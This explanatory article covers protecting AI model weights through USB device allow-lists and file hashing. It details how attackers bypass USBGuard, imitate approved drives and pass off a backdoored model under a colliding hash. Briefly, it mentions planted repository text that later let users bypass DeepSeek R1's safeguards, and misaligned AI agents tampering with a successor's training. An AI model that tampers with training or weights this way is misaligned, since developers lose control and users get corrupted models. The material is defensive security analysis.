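# Allow-Listing Removable Media and Checking the Integrity of AI Model Weights and Training Artefacts

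## What is being protected, and from whom

Allow-listing and integrity checking control what a computer system accepts, and both are much older than modern AI. An allow-list names the devices, programs or files that the system may use, and the system refuses everything else. An integrity check compares an object with a trusted record of what it should be. These controls matter to organisations that train or run large AI models because a model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who replaces the files replaces the model. Removable media, such as USB sticks and external drives, are relevant because people still use them to carry files, including models, between machines that share no network.

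### Weights, checkpoints and the files around them

The most important of these files hold the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A training program starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit a huge body of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the culmination of everything expensive in AI development, and cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

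People also can't read weights the way they read code. A programmer who opens an altered source file may spot the suspicious line, but a few billion altered decimals look much like the originals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change in code, whereas malicious training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Anyone checking whether they have the right model therefore has to rely on some kind of identifier for the file.

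Training produces many versions of the weights before the final one. A large run uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, and some hardware fails during that time. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period in which Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. To avoid starting again, the training program regularly saves the current weights in a checkpoint and loads the latest one after a failure. At that rate, a run may reload stored weights eight or nine times a day, and each reload could bring in the wrong file.

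A checkpoint is much bigger than the weights alone because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each training step. Han and colleagues calculate the size for a common training set-up. Each weight is stored as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. The optimiser also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages, which add 12 bytes. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone take about 2 terabytes and a full checkpoint takes about 14 terabytes.

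Developers often publish weights in a more compact form. *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), lists the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. His *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the company's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes, or little more than half a byte per parameter. A pocket-sized two-terabyte drive can hold all of Kimi K3. By the 14Φ formula, a full training checkpoint for a model of Kimi K3's size would be about 39 terabytes.

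The weights and the checkpoint may each be split across several files. Each GPU worker saves its own piece, or shard, so approving "the checkpoint" means approving every shard and the set as a whole. The other training artefacts are the datasets, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), configuration files, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights loaded alongside the main ones to change a model's behaviour. Small files need as much care as large ones, because someone who could not replace a terabyte of data unnoticed might still replace an adapter or edit the line of a configuration file that sets which weights the server loads.

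All this material moves around. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment for the developer's own staff, public deployment through an interface that customers query online, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. Most copies are in data centres, but some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk on protecting data centres. Even the strictest designs use physical media for some transfers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would disconnect the systems that hold the weights from outside networks and require staff to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media.

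### Stealing a model and replacing one

Information security aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means keeping secrets secret, keeping data and systems uncorrupted, and keeping the service running. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality because someone else now has a copy, even though the owner still has the model. Substituting the weights breaches integrity because the owner continues to run what looks like the approved model but is not. This can happen without any data leaving the owner's premises.

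A defence against the theft of weights may do nothing to prevent tampering. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described controls that limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. These controls take advantage of the weights' large size. If the cap were 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about six months, which leaves the defender plenty of time to notice. But an outbound cap would not stop an attacker from replacing the genuine file with a doctored one, because the doctored file would come in from outside, or an employee with the right permissions would make it on the spot.

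Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and then replaces the legitimate weights with it. Training a convincing imitation of a frontier model from scratch would cost about as much as training the original. Training a copy of the genuine weights a little further is far cheaper, but an outsider has to steal that copy first, and the outbound cap does make that harder. The cap does not hinder an employee who can retrain the model inside the perimeter. Nor does it help with a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, alter and pass on under the original name.

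Banerjee and Aarne think attackers are more likely to corrupt a model by poisoning its training data than by swapping the model or tampering with its weights. They rank direct tampering lower because it is usually easy to detect. Deleting weights leaves conspicuous zeros, and adding random noise causes a jump in the model's error that developers can see by checking their logs. They worry about model swaps as an exception. Their reasoning seems right for crude damage, but tampering and swapping are harder to separate than the ranking suggests. An attacker who retrains the genuine weights for a few hours gets a file with no conspicuous zeros and quite possibly an unremarkable error score, and the result could be called either a modified model or a swapped one. For both attacks, Banerjee and Aarne recommend computing checksums of the weights, signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at each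 stage of development.

They also judge that integrity has received "insufficient attention" from both government and industry. Market pressure encourages companies to protect availability, since an outage costs money at once, and RAND's report provides a threat model and graded defences for confidentiality. Integrity had no equivalent, and RAND itself says that its report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and that integrity is important but outside its scope.

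Stated aims increasingly cover tampering with weights as well as theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most capable models guard against catastrophic harm from "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both malicious modification and removal of weights as critical safety incidents. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later work by the RAND report's first author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage together. The protections themselves are less even. Thiergart and colleagues can specify a hardware limit on theft that holds even if every alarm fails, but for hostile content in incoming data they require screening and quarantine, and concede that reliable detection remains an open research problem.

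### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four classes of attacker and consider states the most likely to attempt an attack on integrity. States have money, patience and a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and their main restraint is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught.

Insiders are the next class of attacker and are moderately likely. They range from junior engineers with hands-on access to the training pipeline to executives who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They are the hardest class for integrity checks to handle, because an insider may be the person who approves the file, updates the list or holds the signing key. Anthropic's policy recommends controls that bind employees "up to and including the company's CEO". The classes overlap, since a state may recruit an insider.

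Misaligned AI agents are AI systems that, during training, developed goals their developers did not intend. If such a system helped develop its successor, it could tamper with the successor's training to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne treat this mostly as a near-future danger. Others already plan for it as a kind of insider threat. Anthropic's policy includes searching the logs of its development work for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Thiergart and colleagues include models that sabotage research in their threat model, though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

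Terrorist groups are the last class. Banerjee and Aarne think they are moderately likely to attempt an attack but less likely than states to succeed, because their limited means restrict them to crude poisoning of public datasets. A check on stored weights would not detect this kind of poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, arguing that corrupting a model is much less profitable than ransomware or theft. That may hold for the frontier developers they have in mind, but it is less convincing for a hospital or a small firm that downloads a model from the internet. A criminal might tamper with that download just to get malware onto the machine.

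RAND grades attackers by capability and defines five security levels (SL) by whom a system can withstand:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
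| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

RAND defines SL5 more weakly than the table can show, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to withstand attack. In 2024, RAND judged that level unattainable with existing means. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attack SL5 must withstand as equivalent to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, and they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

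The levels describe attackers, so they also apply fairly easily to substitution. RAND's recommended measures apply less well because experts chose them with theft in mind, but some help against both. SL3 calls for frequent comparison of systems against a known good configuration, and SL4 for strict allow-listing of applications, presumably because a thief often has to alter a machine before stealing from it.

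### Lists, hashes, keys and signatures

The opposite of an allow-list is a deny-list, which specifies what the system must refuse and lets in everything else. Antivirus software that searches for known malicious programs works this way. A deny-list is close to useless against substitution, because the attacker's file is new and nobody has listed it. An allow-list blocks the new file, provided the system can tell it from the approved one. A system that identifies files by name can't do this if the attacker gives the new file the approved file's name.

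Cryptography provides better identifiers. The simplest is a hash, a short value that anyone can compute from the file alone. Changing one bit of a terabyte of weights will, in practice, change the hash. But an attacker can compute hashes too, so one who can replace both the file and the reference hash stored beside it will pass the check. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation, but anyone checking the code needs the same key. With a digital signature, the signer computes the value with a private key, and everyone else checks it with the matching public key.

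| Value | What a successful check proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one behind the reference value | Anyone who got the reference value from a source they trust |
| MAC | Somebody with the shared key produced the code for exactly this file | Only the holders of that key |
| Digital signature | The private key produced the signature for exactly this file | Anyone who has the signer's genuine public key |

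The difference between the lower two rows matters when organisations deal with each other. If a developer and a customer share a MAC key, either of them could have produced a given code, so the code can't prove to a third party which of them did. A signature can prove that the developer produced it, and the customer can check it without being able to forge one. Banerjee and Aarne use the word "checksum", which also covers codes that only catch accidental damage, and an attacker can craft a different file that matches one of these. Detecting a deliberate swap requires a cryptographic hash. For a model split into many shards, developers usually hash each file and sign the list of hashes.

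People who ask for an integrity check may want to know whether an object is the one they approved, who vouches for it, or whether it is safe to use. A hash can show that the object is the same, provided the reference value is sound. A signature identifies the key that was used, but not whether the key's owner was the one using it. Neither can show that the object is safe. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that code, and the planted text later let users get round the model's safeguards. Anyone who downloaded R1 and compared hashes would have found a match, because the tampering took place before there was a finished file to hash.

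## Recognising a storage device: identifiers, allow-lists and imitation

When a model arrives on a USB drive, the computer can refuse a substitute by rejecting the drive, or by accepting the drive and rejecting the file. Device allow-lists, which determine whether the drive is accepted, are common. *The Impostor Among US(B)* (Dumitru, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 survey in which more than 40% of organisations used some policy of this kind. These allow-lists are weak because the drive itself supplies most of the values the computer uses to decide whether to accept it.

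### From the plug to the mounted disk

USB carries keyboards, cameras, network adapters and disks over the same connectors, so a computer cannot tell from the socket what has arrived. It finds out through an exchange that engineers call enumeration. Tian, Scaife and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2018 survey of USB attacks and defences, describe the order up to the loading of drivers, and a disk then needs one more step:

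1. The computer, or host, detects a voltage change on the data pins, which shows that a device is present and how fast it can communicate.
2. The host requests the device descriptor, which holds a vendor ID for the maker, a product ID for the model and often a serial number.
3. It resets the device and assigns it an address for later messages.
4. It requests the descriptors of the device's interfaces. An interface is one function of the device, with a code for its type: 03 for keyboards and mice, 08 for storage, 09 for hubs.
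5. The operating system loads a driver for each interface.
6. If the interface is storage, the driver presents the device as a disk and the system mounts it, which makes the files visible. Linux desktops usually do this without being asked.

A single USB device can have several interfaces. A headset may have four: a microphone, two speakers, and volume buttons that count as a keyboard. A memory stick with a hidden keyboard inside is therefore normal under the USB protocol.

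An allow-list acts between the fourth and fifth steps, when the host has the device's descriptors but has not yet loaded a driver. The Linux kernel has been able to hold devices back at this point since 2007. *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2007) explains that the kernel authorises every device by default, but an administrator can make it hold back new devices until a program with full privileges approves them. The administrator can also have it accept only devices on internal ports, or approve only some of a device's interfaces. Since version 6.9, whoever builds the kernel can choose the default (Phoronix, *Linux 6.9 Adds New Build-Time Control Whether To Authorize Attached USB Devices*).

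The timing limits what the list can do. The host has to read and interpret the descriptors before it can compare them with anything, so any device can reach a flaw in that early code. Tian and colleagues note that attackers can exploit some flaws during enumeration, when the only barrier is physically connecting the device. Refusing a driver still removes a lot of exposure, since one automated testing tool found more than 40 bugs in Linux's USB drivers in 2017. For the substitution of weights, the more important limit is that the files appear only at the sixth step, after the list has been checked.

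### How USBGuard matches a device

The kernel's switch needs something to operate it, and on Linux that is usually USBGuard, a background service with a small rule language. Red Hat's *Protecting systems against intrusive USB devices*, a guide for administrators, shows a storage device that reports the name "Voyager". A rule to allow it could read:

`allow id 1b1c:1ab1 serial "000024937962" name "Voyager" with-interface 08:06:50`

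The `id` is the vendor ID followed by the product ID. The last value means that the device has one interface, for storage. If someone added a keyboard interface to this stick, it would no longer match the rule. The service checks its rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and blocks the device if none do. According to the USBGuard documentation, this default lets a desktop program ask the user what to do.

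A rule can also block or reject a device. Blocking withholds authorisation but keeps the device on the system's list, so an administrator can approve it later. Rejecting removes the device from the system, which then ignores it. Both stop the device working without affecting the files on it.

How much a rule proves depends on which values it names:

| What the rule matches | What it lets in | What an imitator needs |
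|---|---|---|
| Interface type | Any device that reports only a storage interface | An ordinary USB stick |
| Maker and product | Any stick of that model | The same model from a shop |
| Maker, product and serial number | Normally one stick | The serial number, and a device that can be made to report it |
| Hash of all attributes | A device that reports every value identically | Every value that went into the hash |

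A rule that checks only the device type works well against hidden keyboards but does almost nothing to prevent substitution, because the attacker's stick is also a storage device. The serial number is the first value that distinguishes one stick from others of the same model, but some devices do not report one. For those devices, USBGuard's policy generator adds the physical port to the rule, so the device can connect only there.

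The hash in the last row differs from the hash of a file of weights because USBGuard computes it from the attributes the device reports, not from the contents of the disk. Its advantage is strictness, since it covers every one of those attributes. Pulse Security's *Bypassing USBGuard on Linux* (2024) says USBGuard's developers recommend it for that reason. Red Hat, however, tells administrators to avoid hash attributes because they might not persist. For a handful of transfer drives, a rule that lists the maker, product, serial number and interfaces seems a fair compromise, because it keeps most of the strictness and people can read it.

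Who controls an allow-list matters as much as what it contains. USBGuard can automatically generate an initial policy that allows every device connected at the time, including any that should not be there. Red Hat warns that if administrators leave the service's access controls unconfigured, any local user can change the policy. An insider with that access can approve their own drive instead of imitating an approved one.

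### Device control on Windows

Microsoft's equivalent is device control in Defender for Endpoint, its security product for company computers. It relies on similar identifiers, including the device ID, vendor ID, serial number and bus type (the kind of connection). Device control is off by default, and turning it on does not by itself produce an allow-list. According to Microsoft's policy documentation, a device that no policy covers still gets access unless the security team changes the default from Allow to Deny. With the default left at Allow, the policies work as a deny-list. USBGuard blocks devices that no rule covers by default.

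The Windows system gives finer control over what happens after a drive connects. Packt's *Device control*, a chapter in a handbook on the product, describes separate permissions to read, write and execute, with exceptions for particular devices. A site that receives models could let its machines read an approved drive but not write to it, which would stop malware on those machines from altering the copy the drive carries onward. The product can also log each decision. The log fields Microsoft documents include the device's serial number, maker and product, and the verdict, which would help an investigator trace how a bad file came in.

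A strict allow-list can lock users out of their computers by blocking the keyboard or a hub it connects through. Keyboards often connect through one or more hubs, which are also USB devices, so Microsoft warns administrators to list every device in that chain. This risk tempts designers to allow keyboards as a class.

### Resemblance and identity

The case against trusting a device allow-list is short:

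1. The list identifies a device by values that the device reports.
2. Anyone can build or reprogram a device to report any values.
3. So a match shows that a device resembles the approved one, and does not show that it is the approved one.

The first premise has an exception. The host can identify the physical port a device is using without relying on the device. *Making USB Great Again with USBFILTER* (Tian, Scaife and colleagues, 2016) uses this to tie a computer's real keyboard and mouse to their ports, so an impostor would have to unplug the real device and take its place. USBGuard's documentation also notes that the genuine device will occupy its port most of the time. This is reasonable for a keyboard but much less so for removable media, because a transfer drive is usually unplugged, which leaves its port free.

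The second premise became widely known through BadUSB, which Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of the German security company SRLabs presented in 2014. A USB stick contains a controller chip whose own software, or firmware, composes the descriptors. SRLabs found that nothing prevented reprogramming on very common controller chips. Dark Reading's *When Good USB Devices Go Bad* reported from the Black Hat conference that Nohl and Lell reverse-engineered and patched such firmware in under two months and could make a stick act as a keyboard. Nohl told SC Magazine that a device "tells a computer what it is", and it can disconnect and register again as something else.

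*The Fundamental Insecurity of USB* (Schneier, 2014) explains that this attack was possible because devices accepted new firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and because nobody had a trusted copy of the firmware to use as a reference value when checking a suspect device. A compromised computer could also rewrite a USB stick's firmware, and the stick could then attack the next computer.

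An attacker can also imitate a device without rewriting a commercial stick, because development boards can act as USB devices and send whatever descriptors their owner chooses. Seven years before BadUSB, Perez-Gonzalez warned in the kernel's documentation that anyone with such a kit could fake descriptors, and he called checking the type alone the worst verification possible.

Allow-lists help against the original BadUSB demonstration, because a USB stick that adds a keyboard interface changes its descriptors and no longer matches a rule that specifies them. But an attacker who wants to replace a model doesn't need a keyboard interface. Their firmware can leave every descriptor unchanged and return different data when the host reads the disk.

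USBGuard's developers concede that someone can get past the list by emulating a device on it. They point out, correctly, that the imitator has to know what the list contains and, where a device has a unique serial number, that number too. This requirement is enough to defeat a stranger who leaves an infected stick in the car park. That is a real threat, since Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people picked up 98% of the drives researchers had scattered and opened files on 45% of them.

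An allow-list of serial numbers does little to stop a more determined attacker, because a serial number isn't secret. The device sends it unencrypted to every computer it is plugged into. A courier, a visitor or a colleague who borrows an approved drive for a minute can plug it into a laptop and read every value the rule checks. The administrator who keeps the list already has those values. In RAND's grading of attackers, such a list might inconvenience the opportunists at SL2, but SL3 includes insiders such as that colleague or administrator.

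### A disk that passed for a keyboard

A device can sometimes get past an allow-list without copying an approved device's values. USBGuard's developers had argued in its documentation that no device could pass a properly written interface policy by faking its interfaces and then use a forbidden interface. In 2024 Pulse Security, a New Zealand consultancy, found that this claim depends heavily on which policies count as properly written.

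Pulse considered a USBGuard rule that allows any device whose only interfaces are of the keyboard-and-mouse type, whatever its vendor or product ID. The rule would block a device that reports a storage interface, but a device that reports only a keyboard interface could still be given the storage driver, because USBGuard and the kernel make separate decisions from separate fields. USBGuard approves the device by its interface type. The kernel then chooses a driver, in many cases by vendor and product ID, using lists of known devices compiled into it. The mass-storage driver alone has more than 600 such entries.

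A device can therefore report the type of a keyboard together with the IDs of a known storage product. In Pulse's test, USBGuard allowed the device, the keyboard driver tried to attach and failed, and the storage driver attached instead. The computer then had a working disk under a policy meant to admit only keyboards, mice and hubs. If a rule also fixes the vendor and product IDs, an attacker can't choose IDs that load a different driver.

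The finding mattered beyond a few badly written rules because GNOME, one of the main Linux desktops, had built the vulnerable pattern into its defaults. On a computer with USBGuard installed, GNOME versions after 3.36, which came out in 2020, override the administrator's rules. They apply no USB protection while the screen is unlocked, and they allow every hub, keyboard and mouse while it is locked. According to the source code, these devices are allowed so that someone whose keyboard has failed can plug in another and log in. An administrator can extend the protection to unlocked sessions, but Pulse found that the bypass still worked.

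Pulse notified GNOME's security team on 27 February 2024. On 13 March the team replied that it did not consider this a security issue in GNOME. The vulnerability was still listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2024-38394. The kernel chooses the driver, which supports GNOME's position, and GNOME also locks the screen when a new device appears under active protection, which makes attacks by rapid typing less effective. But if the desktop replaces an administrator's strict USBGuard rule with a lax one, the administrator has reason to call that a security problem. Pulse advised switching off GNOME's integration and managing explicit rules in USBGuard directly.

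The immediate risk for an organisation that moves weights on drives is that an unapproved disk will mount on a machine that is supposed to reject it. Any other check can fail in the same way if it examines one field while the component that acts on the result uses a different one.

### Filtering every packet

A stronger design continues to check a device's traffic after it has connected. USBFILTER, which Tian and colleagues built for Linux in 2016, works like a network firewall. It runs in the kernel, between the device drivers and the USB controller, and checks every packet against a set of rules. A rule can use 21 conditions, covering the device, the physical port, the contents of the packet and the program that requested the transfer. Tian and colleagues used it to disable a headset's microphone without disabling its speakers, and to stop a particular user from writing to a flash drive.

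Unlike a simple list, this approach also limits what an approved device can do. Under a strict policy, a malicious device must first impersonate an approved one, and even then it can exchange only the traffic allowed for that device, so a fake disk could not send keystrokes.

Checking packets slows transfers of large files more than small ones. Each check took 2.6 microseconds on average with 20 rules loaded and 9.7 with 100. The effect was barely measurable for files averaging up to about a megabyte, but throughput fell by 14.7% at 10 megabytes and by 18.4% at 100 megabytes, from 8.7 to 7.1 megabytes a second. Model shards typically run to gigabytes, so the 100-megabyte result is the better guide, and a slowdown of that size would make a copy take more than a fifth longer. These measurements come from a 2016 set-up with a USB 2.0 port, and a newer machine might do better or worse.

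USBFILTER gives only limited protection for integrity. For speed, it does not inspect data sent from the device to the host, which is the route a substituted file would take. Apart from the port, its rules also rely on the same self-reported identifiers, which the USBFILTER paper says are not strong authentication.

### Making the device prove who it is

Instead of trusting a value the device reports, a host can use cryptography to check that the device holds a secret. The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the industry body behind the USB standard, has a specification for this, originally called USB Type-C Authentication. Each device stores up to eight private keys, each with a chain of certificates that leads back to an authority the host trusts. The host first asks for short digests of those certificates and reads a full chain if it does not recognise them. It then sends a random 32-byte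 number, and the device returns a signature computed over that number, its own reply and a hash of its descriptors. A device that copies every descriptor still cannot produce the signature without the private key, and replaying a recorded answer fails because the number is new each time.

Four of the eight slots are for certificates under USB-IF's own authority. The other four are open to manufacturers and administrators, as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI explains in Bouchinet (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] Support for usb authentication*. An AI developer could use one of these four to put its own certificate on each transfer drive, and its machines could refuse any device without it.

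In their 2018 survey, Tian and colleagues tested the design with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They gave the attacker control of the device's firmware, as in BadUSB. The private key stayed safe, but a successful authentication guaranteed neither the device's identity nor its functions. One attack exploited the host's record of certificates it had already verified. Because certificates are public, an impostor could send the digest of a known one and pass for a known device. Even after the researchers removed this shortcut, malicious firmware could answer with its own certificate and key. The guarantees held only when the researchers assumed verified firmware.

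The second attack depends partly on the model's assumption that certificate chains always pass verification. A host that trusted only its owner's certificate authority should reject a home-made chain. Rewritten firmware on a genuine device is harder to guard against. The signature covers a hash of the descriptors, but the firmware supplies them, so it can have the genuine key sign a false description. Tian and colleagues add that the specification offers no way to revoke a certificate after a key leaks, and they doubt that a $10 product could keep its key from a well-equipped attacker.

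Adoption has been a bigger obstacle than any of these flaws. When the protocol came out, audioXpress' *USB 3.0 Promoter Group Defines Authentication Protocol for USB Type-C* noted that products using it would keep control over their own security policies. In 2018, Tian and colleagues counted two commercial products that supported it, a piece of software and a power controller. USB-IF (2019) launched a certification programme in January 2019, with DigiCert running the certificates, and described the protocol as optional. USB-IF's *USB Authentication Specification Rev. 1.0* (2019) is apparently still the current version, since ANSSI's developers knew of no later one in 2025.

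ANSSI's developers wrote Linux support for USB authentication in 2025 to try to break the deadlock, but had tested it only against a simulated device. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's USB code, asked whether any real devices existed, and they answered "Not yet". He did not want to add a feature for hardware that nobody sold, and he asked whether Windows would support it, since no maker would build such a device for Linux alone. In January 2026, USB-IF's logo requirements still called for an authentication test only for products that support authentication.

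Even if hardware that supports authentication were on sale, hosts would still encounter older devices that cannot answer a challenge for years to come. The first version of the French patches, Bouchinet (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 3/4] usb*, marked such devices as authenticated so as not to block them. An attacker could exploit that default by presenting a device that lacked the feature. The second version added a setting that refuses these devices, and an organisation guarding weights would need to turn it on so that the check fails closed.

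### Taking away the ports

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by physically blocking its USB ports with glue or locks. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on software or on anything a device reports. Tian and colleagues remark in the USBFILTER paper that, without such barriers, an organisation cannot be sure whether someone has carried data out. A less drastic option is to have the kernel refuse every external port, or to have USBFILTER drop all traffic on one port so that it supplies only power. Both work only while the kernel is sound. Some administrators go further and set a machine to shut down when an unknown device appears.

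Gluing ports shut suits the thousands of machines that have no reason to accept a drive. But a developer that relies on removable media must leave some ports usable, and even under the draft SL5 standard, hand-carried transfers need a port. At those ports, the organisation depends on device checks and on rules for handling drives, such as those in SP 1334, a guide from the US standards agency NIST.

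### An approved drive with different contents

Suppose the transfer drive is allow-listed by maker, product, serial number and interfaces, and one shard of the model on it is replaced. Someone could do this at home overnight, or malware could do it on the machine that wrote the drive. Replacing the file doesn't change the drive's descriptors, so USBGuard still finds a match and allows the drive. Even perfect cryptographic authentication would correctly allow it, because it is the approved drive.

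Attackers have long used USB drives to spread malware. Tian and colleagues list Stuxnet, which allegedly attacked nuclear centrifuges behind an air gap, among the malware that spread on USB storage. A device allow-list will not block malware carried on a drive the site already trusts.

The Linux documentation outlines a remedy that checks the drive's contents. Its sample script temporarily authorises the drive, mounts it, hashes a marker file on it and withdraws authorisation if the hash is wrong. Perez-Gonzalez calls this "lame" and recommends proper certificates. Anyone who can read the drive can copy the marker file to another one, and checking the marker does not verify the other files. The script also has to mount an untrusted drive to run the check.

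A computer can receive altered data even when the drive and its files are genuine. Dumitru and colleagues built a device that plugs into the same hub as an approved drive and answers in its place. In USB 2.0, the host's requests go out to every device on the bus. The reply doesn't identify its sender, so the host treats it as coming from the device it addressed. The attacker's device listens for a request to the drive and replies first. In one test, it replaced the contents of a text file as Windows copied it. In another, it altered a Linux system as a computer booted from the drive, swapping the menu labels for encrypted and unencrypted storage.

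The attack bypassed all five access-control products tested, including USBGuard and USBFILTER, because these products act on messages that the USB controller has already attributed to the wrong device. Recognising the drive by subtler signs, such as its timing or electrical emissions, would also fail, because the real drive is present and would pass the test.

Whether the attack works depends on the hardware. Dumitru and colleagues found that 14 of 29 hubs were vulnerable to at least one form of it, but only one of the 13 newer USB 3.x hubs allowed false data through. They could not attack the ports of a computer's own root hub or traffic running at USB 3.x speeds, because those requests go only to the device concerned. Most bulk transfers of weights therefore avoid the attack, since few people would choose USB 2.0 for them. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take at least seven hours at USB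 2.0's maximum rate and could take less than one at USB 3.0's. A model adapter or configuration file is more exposed because it is small enough to transfer quickly over either. Plugging the drive straight into the computer removes the shared hub.

### A drive that is not USB

USBGuard's rules cover only USB devices, so they do not apply to a drive on an internal disk connector or a disc in an internal optical drive. The removable-storage rules in Windows device control also cover optical drives, SD cards and disks on the older SCSI connection. Allow-lists can therefore be used for other hardware, although particular tools may not support it.

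An allow-list can have even less evidence to work with for Thunderbolt devices than for USB ones. Thunderbolt, which often shares the USB Type-C socket, connects external devices to PCI, the computer's internal bus for fast components. According to Bouchinet, Linux decides whether to trust a PCI device only by whether its port is marked as external and untrusted, and does not check the device cryptographically. Other developers are working on support for SPDM, a protocol that would let PCI devices authenticate themselves. Thunderclap, a set of vulnerabilities that Edge (2019) reported on, shows the need for this, since it exposed computers to rogue devices on every version of Thunderbolt then in use.

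Memory cards and discs are harder to allow-list because the reader or drive supplies the identifiers, while the card or disc holds the data. When someone puts an SD card into a USB reader, the descriptors come from the reader, so a rule that approves the reader by serial number still approves it after they swap the card. Similarly, approving an optical drive allows any disc inserted in it. To tell one card or disc from another, the system has to examine the data on it.

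## Recognising a file: hashes, signatures and signed lists

A check on a file's contents works the same way whether the file arrives on a USB stick, on a disc or over a network. With a modern hash function, it is very hard to produce a different file with the same hash. Attackers have a better chance if they replace the reference value, compromise the signing key or tamper with a file that the check doesn't cover.

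### Making and comparing a reference value

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) sets out the check in three lines. If *A* is the approved file and *H* is the hash function, the reference value is *d* = *H*(*A*). When a file *A′* arrives later, the program computes *d′* = *H*(*A′*), and the file has changed if *d′* ≠ *d*. With SHA-256, a common choice for model files, *d* is 256 bits long whether the file is a one-line configuration or a terabyte of weights.

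A reference value describes the file only as it was when someone computed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. If the developer first computes the hash at publication, it will match the altered model. CoSAI recommends signing the model as early as possible and checking it as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads it into memory, although even that check misses changes made after loading.

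The comparison also has to cover the whole hash. Someone comparing two hashes by eye may check only the first eight characters, which hold 32 bits, and an attacker can match those by trying about four billion variants of a file. It is safer to have a program compare the hashes.

### When the supplier prepares both files

Collision resistance is the difficulty of finding any two files with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance is the difficulty of finding a different file with the same hash as a given file. Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can choose both files. Similarly, two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, even though it is unlikely that anyone shares a specific person's birthday.

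A random file matches a given *n*-bit hash with probability 1 in 2^n, so an attacker needs about 2^n attempts to match one particular file. Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash, takes far fewer. Because *k* files form about *k*²/2 pairs, some pair is likely to match once *k* reaches roughly 2^(n/2). For a 32-bit hash, matching a given file takes about 4.3 billion attempts, but about 77,000 files give an even chance of a collision. For SHA-256 the numbers are 2^256 and 2^128, both too many to be feasible. Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, though matching a given file remains impractical for both.

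An outsider who wants to replace an approved model has to match a hash that is already fixed. A contractor who supplies the model can instead prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same hash, submit the clean one for testing, and deliver the other after approval. Any signature on the clean model will also be valid for the backdoored one, because the signer signed only the hash. Model weights make this easier, because changing the last digits of a few weights can produce a huge number of variants that behave alike.

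An organisation that still uses MD5 is therefore reasonably safe from a stranger, but not from its supplier or an engineer on the team that hands over the weights.

### A hash stored beside the file

Many publishers put a text file of hashes in the same folder as the download. This works well for detecting accidental damage. A truncated copy or a failing disk changes the model but not the text file, so the model's hash no longer matches the one listed.

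A reference hash stored in the same folder as the file does not protect against an attacker who can write to that folder and replace both. As Dhekne puts it, the replacement pair remains "internally consistent". The organisation can prevent this by keeping the reference hash somewhere the attacker cannot write, or by protecting it with a key.

Dhekne's own tool, Modelstamp, saves a manifest beside the model with the model's SHA-256 hash. It can protect that manifest with an HMAC, a message authentication code computed with a hash function and a shared key. Dhekne tested eight attack scenarios, and the tool behaved as designed in all of them, but the design allows some attacks. Someone who held the shared key could forge a valid manifest, and an old model passed if its old manifest came with it.

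Modelstamp also records the versions of Python and the libraries the model depends on, because an unchanged file can behave differently when the software around it changes. In 14 tests, it distinguished changes to relevant libraries from changes to unrelated ones. A hash of the model alone would not detect these changes, though a changed version does not prove that the model will misbehave.

### One signature for a whole model

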